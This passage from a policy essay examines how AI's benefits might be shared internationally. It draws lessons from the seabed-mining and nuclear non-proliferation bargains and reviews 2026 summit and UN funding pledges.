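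The country also has to worry that the leading state will later cut the access it promised. After two years, the country's engineers have found other jobs, and restarting its project would cost an extra $4 billion. The project would then lose $2.4 billion, so the leading state could cut access to almost nothing without fearing a restart. A careful government would therefore ask for something it could keep, such as money in advance, chips on its own territory or a model's weights. But chips and weights would also make it easier for the country to break its own promise.

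### Dangerous models and weaker partners

Sharing AI widely could help criminals and hostile governments carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This risk is a strong objection to publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The objection is weaker when a company keeps the model on its own computers and can block users, and it hardly applies to a tool that recognises crop diseases. It applies to sharing money only if the government receiving it would spend it on dangerous AI.

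Leading states might also use sharing to coerce weaker ones. Dennis and colleagues describe how a government could restrict exports of a technology that a weaker country could otherwise have bought, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan supported slowing the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

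Even a generous offer can leave a country dependent on the supplier. If its hospitals spend five years reorganising around a foreign AI system and the supplier then cuts them off, they may be worse off than if they had never used it. A country that pays full price faces the same risk, so the risk is a reason to use several suppliers or open models rather than to refuse help.

Finally, leading states may not want to share. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that its rivalry with China strongly affects how AI's benefits spread. That rivalry can also make both countries more generous. China promises to help poorer countries build AI infrastructure, and the United States wants them to buy American technology. Both may make good offers to a large country whose support they want, but a small country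 that neither needs will get none.

### Minerals on the seabed

In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that the deep seabed beyond any country's waters, and its minerals, were "the common heritage of mankind". No country voted against the declaration. Nobody was mining there yet, but many governments expected its nickel, copper and cobalt to be very valuable.

The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this principle into detailed terms. A company that wanted to mine would have to propose two sites of equal value and leave one to an international authority. The authority would have its own mining company. Rich countries would help finance it, and private miners would have to sell it their technology on fair terms. The convention would also limit output to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

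Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention, and few industrial countries ratified it. In 1994, shortly before it took effect, governments agreed to drop the compulsory technology sales, the output limits and the duty to finance the authority's mining company. They also guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. Most industrial countries then ratified the convention, but the United States never has. In April 2025, Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining the international seabed. By the end of that year, commercial mining had not begun, so there were no profits to share.

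The early declaration's principle survived, along with the authority and the rule about setting aside a second site. But the terms that would have cost industrial countries most were gone before anyone had earned any money. Setting the terms early made little difference, because those countries had the technology and could stay out. A treaty on sharing AI that left out the United States and China would have the same problem. It would also have a harder one, because companies already own their models, whereas nobody owned the seabed.

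A defender of the 1994 changes could say that the original terms were written for a mining boom that never came, and that weaker terms with most industrial countries taking part were better than strict terms without them. This suggests that an early treaty should set simple rules and leave the details until later. The rule about the second site is also easier to enforce than a claim on profits years afterwards, because it applies when the company needs a permit.

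### The nuclear bargain

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses, a programme known as Atoms for Peace. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this sharing part of a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

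This bargain has lasted much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, and nearly every country has joined the treaty. Sharing doesn't fully explain this, since many countries relied on American military protection or never wanted a bomb.

The countries that gave up nuclear weapons got less than they had hoped. The International Atomic Energy Agency's fund for technical help aims to raise only about €100 million a year, from voluntary contributions, for some 150 countries. The nuclear powers have not disarmed, and Dennis and colleagues note that the treaty's unequal terms have become more contentious.

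Civilian nuclear assistance has also contributed to weapons. India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then tightened their rules, which many developing countries saw as breaking the treaty's promise to share nuclear technology. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, though other researchers dispute how much the assistance mattered. The problem could be worse with AI, because inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant uses, but the same AI model might help design both a medicine and a toxin.

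The nuclear bargain suggests that an early promise can last for decades if each side keeps something the other wants. Suppliers could withhold fuel and equipment, and the other countries could pursue nuclear weapons. Poor countries had no comparable leverage in the seabed negotiations. The nuclear bargain also shows the danger of vague promises. Inspectors check in detail whether countries without nuclear weapons keep their side, but the promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of technology doesn't specify an amount. A country that accepts AI inspections should ask for specific amounts of computing power or money, on set dates.

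### What governments have promised so far

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in its series held in the Global South. Its declaration, which NewsX published in full, states that AI's promise is best realised only when humanity shares its benefits. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counted 88 countries and international organisations endorsing it, including the United States and China, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave the number as 91. The declaration has seven themes, among them wider access to AI resources, economic growth and trustworthy systems. But its principles are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* points out, so endorsing it does not oblige the United States or China to share anything.

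Businesses pledged much larger sums. India's technology minister said the summit had secured more than $250 billion in commitments to invest in infrastructure, while the headline of *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the figure at $200 billion. These investments could create jobs and computing capacity in India, but investors expect a return, and the investments do little for countries that investors find less attractive.

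At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. His target was $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue (UN News, 2026). The target is less than 50 cents for each person in the Global South, and less than a twentieth of the value of Anthropic's public benefit fund when the company went public.

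Even that sum is only a target. A report by Guterres lists possible sources, all voluntary, including bonds backed by donors' future pledges and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI skills, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN-backed network that will share expertise, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

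Donors have committed some money outside the UN. Besides the American pledge of $100 million, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners announced about $100 million in 2023 for AI projects in Africa. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have planned a $1 billion programme in Kenya, including a laboratory for local entrepreneurs. In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues judged that no existing scheme was large or inclusive enough to share AI's benefits comprehensively worldwide, and that is still true despite voluntary principles and a $3 billion target.

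Poorer countries also have little say in the rules. A UN study of seven major AI agreements made outside the UN found that the G7 countries, with 9% of the world's people, had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. In September 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits, and Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI.

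Rich countries can provide some help without waiting for a treaty. Dennis and colleagues recommend that they start by paying for digital infrastructure and for narrow AI tools in health care and farming, which carry little risk. A village that gets electricity and a phone mast in 2027 will benefit even if AGI never arrives. Both would also be much harder for a foreign government to take away than a subscription to an AI service.
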